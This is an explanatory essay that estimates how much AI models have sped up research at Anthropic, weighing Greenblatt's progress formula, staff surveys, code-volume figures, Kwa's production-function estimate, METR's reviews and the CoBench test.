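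Research is not the only source of progress, since companies also train their models with more and more computing power. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs. AI speeds up only the algorithms, so the overall pace is

2/3 × 2.1 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

times what it was. For a doubling, the algorithms would have to improve 2.5 times as fast, because 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. That takes a labour speed-up of about 5.3.

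Anthropic's estimate of ten times the observed uplift would mean a speed-up of about 40 times. By Greenblatt's formula, that would make progress more than five times as fast. The exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25 instead of 0.55 for progress to only double with the same two-thirds share. The table shows how much the exponent matters.

| Labour speed-up | Overall progress, exponent 0.55 | Overall progress, exponent 0.25 |
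|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic) | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| 4 (staff estimate) | 1.76 | 1.28 |
| 5.3 | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| 40 | 5.40 | 2.01 |

Greenblatt finds any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. At 0.7, a doubling needs a labour speed-up of only 3.7, so the staff estimate of 4 would already exceed that. At 0.3, it needs about 21. An exponent of 0.25 is slightly outside that range but not absurd.

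Diminishing returns might explain some of the disagreement. Anthropic expects extra research effort to achieve less as time goes on, whereas Greenblatt calculates only the immediate change in pace. Anthropic might also mean that its survey result would have to be 40, if people's answers bear little relation to how fast they work. It hasn't published the calculation, so outsiders can't tell. Greenblatt wants Anthropic to publish its model or have a third party review it, and to say how it worded the survey question and how long people took to answer.

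The estimate depends as much on the survey answer as on the formula. Greenblatt guessed that the true labour speed-up was about 1.55 times, not 4, which would mean progress was only 18% faster. If he came to believe the speed-up really was 4, he would expect AI to fully automate coding in about 1.3 years instead of four years.

By Greenblatt's numbers, researchers who worked 5.3 times as fast would double the pace of progress, even if all of them still had jobs. Anthropic's daily experience is therefore less reassuring than it sounds, because the company could be right that Mythos Preview was nowhere near replacing its researchers and still be wrong about how much progress had sped up.

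### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), published two months after the system card, reports that as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that staff merged into Anthropic's codebase. Before Claude Code launched in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In January 2026, Boris Cherny had put it at "pretty much 100%", perhaps because he was counting something different.

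The typical engineer also merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. The company says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, which removes one incentive to inflate the figure, but programmers may still write more because it has become easy.

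The article also explains the staff estimate more clearly. In a March poll of 130 people in research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without any AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". If this is the survey in the system card, the question excluded work that people took on only because AI had made it easy. Anthropic expected the true uplift to be somewhat lower, but found it plausible that many of its technical staff were doing their core work several times faster.

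However, the volume of code includes a lot of work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Such fixes help customers, but they don't necessarily bring the next model sooner.

Engineering is only part of the research, and Anthropic thinks people are still better at choosing which problems to work on. To test this kind of judgment, it found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time, up from 51% for a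 model released the previous November.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, so those figures don't show that the model has better judgment than they do. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, since all the models were tested on the same moments. If the rise continues, people may lose their advantage in the part of the work that currently limits how much AI can speed up research.

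### Kwa's estimate from the code

Kwa tried to work out what 8 times as much code implies for a researcher's total output. The calculation uses a standard economic formula:

output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

where β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets β at one half and assumes that AI doesn't help with anything except code. Suppose a researcher used to produce 4 units of code and 4 of other work a week, for an output of √(4 × 4) = 4. With AI, the researcher produces 32 units of code and still 4 of other work, for an output of √(32 × 4) = 11.3. That is 2.8 times as much, or √8.

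Kwa then varied how easily code and other work can replace each other, and the answer stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range. If they replace each other poorly, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. To produce 8 times as much code, they must have become about 23 times as fast at it, which leaves them much more time for other work. If the two replace each other easily, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a coding speed-up of about 5 is enough. The two effects nearly cancel when code output increases by a factor of 8.

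The result is much more sensitive to β. If researchers spent 30% of their time coding before AI, the same formula gives 8^0.3 ≈ 1.9, and if they spent 70%, 8^0.7 ≈ 4.3. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people suggested when asked. Anthropic could replace this guess with a real figure if it had records of how its staff spent their time in 2024.

Kwa's formula also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's first trial, ten developers who did tasks both with and without AI wrote about 1.83 times as many lines when they could use it, with a 95% range of 1.22 to 2.57. If Anthropic's code is longer than necessary by the same factor, the real increase in code is 8 / 1.83 ≈ 4.4 times, and researcher output has risen by a factor of √4.4 ≈ 2.1.

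Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than this. Output per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and then rose to 5.8 and then 8 times. Later models don't seem to write much wordier code than the 2025 models did, so most of that rise should be real.

The code could still be of little value. Kwa allowed for this by assuming that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. But that estimate still depends on people dividing their time sensibly. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it should be and half of it is nearly worthless, real output has risen by a factor of 8 / (1.5 × 2) ≈ 2.7, and researcher output by a factor of only √2.7 ≈ 1.6.

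Kwa settled on about 2.5 and thinks a figure below 2 is unlikely, though others at METR disagree. The 2.8 could also be too low, since it rises to 3.2 if AI makes the other half of the work 1.3 times as productive too.

Even a researcher uplift of 2.8 is consistent with Anthropic's finding that AI hadn't doubled the pace of progress. By Greenblatt's formula, that uplift makes research 1.77 times as fast and overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. Greenblatt puts the uplift needed to double overall progress at 5.3. Kwa expects the company to reach a doubling at about 3.5, but this lower figure is for research speed alone. Anthropic's threshold is about the pace of AI progress, so 5.3 seems the better comparison.

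### August and September 2026

Outside reviewers had questioned Anthropic's reasoning before the figures on code appeared. In May, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of the company's February risk report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. In the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR had seen non-public material, so its objection wasn't simply that Anthropic had kept its evidence secret.

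In the August report, Anthropic again found that AI was helping but hadn't doubled the pace. SiliconANGLE reported that the company was "less confident in this assessment" than before. Anthropic's best tests no longer distinguished strong models from stronger ones, and the company saw early signs of a possible acceleration.

Anthropic built a new test, CoBench, from real problems its engineers had solved. A model gets the code, logs and internal messages as they were at the time and has to find the cause of the problem. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, the later Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and an unreleased internal model scored 62.8%, according to thezvi. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%.

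CoBench is a better guide to whether AI can replace engineers than to how much it speeds them up. An engineer whose assistant finds the cause of six problems in ten might get much more done, even if the other four still need a person. The problems are also harder than average, because Anthropic left out those that Mythos Preview could reliably solve.

By the time of the September system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, Anthropic had better evidence about the steeper trend. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 on Anthropic's combined index, compared with 160.7 for Claude Opus 5 and 159.5 for Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump that shifted the whole trend upwards, and that later models were improving at about the old rate.

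The return to the old rate fits what the researchers said in their interviews. A human discovery could cause a one-time jump in scores that later models keep, whereas a feedback loop should have kept scores rising at the faster rate. But each score has a 95% range 9 to 11 points wide, so small changes in the rate would be hard to detect. The return to the old rate is also consistent with AI offsetting a slowdown that would otherwise have happened.

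METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release and suspected that staff had overestimated their uplift from Mythos Preview when they put it at 4, but it hadn't examined the survey's method or made its own estimate. METR expected Mythos 5.1 to provide more uplift than Mythos Preview. It found the new model especially strong at research tasks with quick, clear feedback but below expert level at work that called for judgment, and thought it unlikely to automate research projects lasting several weeks.

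Anthropic's conclusion that AI did not cause a sustained doubling also rests on internal measures of acceleration, many of which it removed from the public version of the August report. The company has good reason to keep them secret, since they could reveal to rivals what it is working on. But readers can't check whether the measures separate AI's contribution from the effects of more staff and computing power, as the threshold is meant to do.

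The measures also lag behind events, and Anthropic acknowledges that it would struggle to detect a very recent acceleration. This delay matters more as progress gets faster. Suppose the company needs six months of data to tell a lasting doubling in the pace of progress from another one-time jump. By then, its models will have improved as much as they once would have in a year, and the company will have had six months less to finish the protections it planned.
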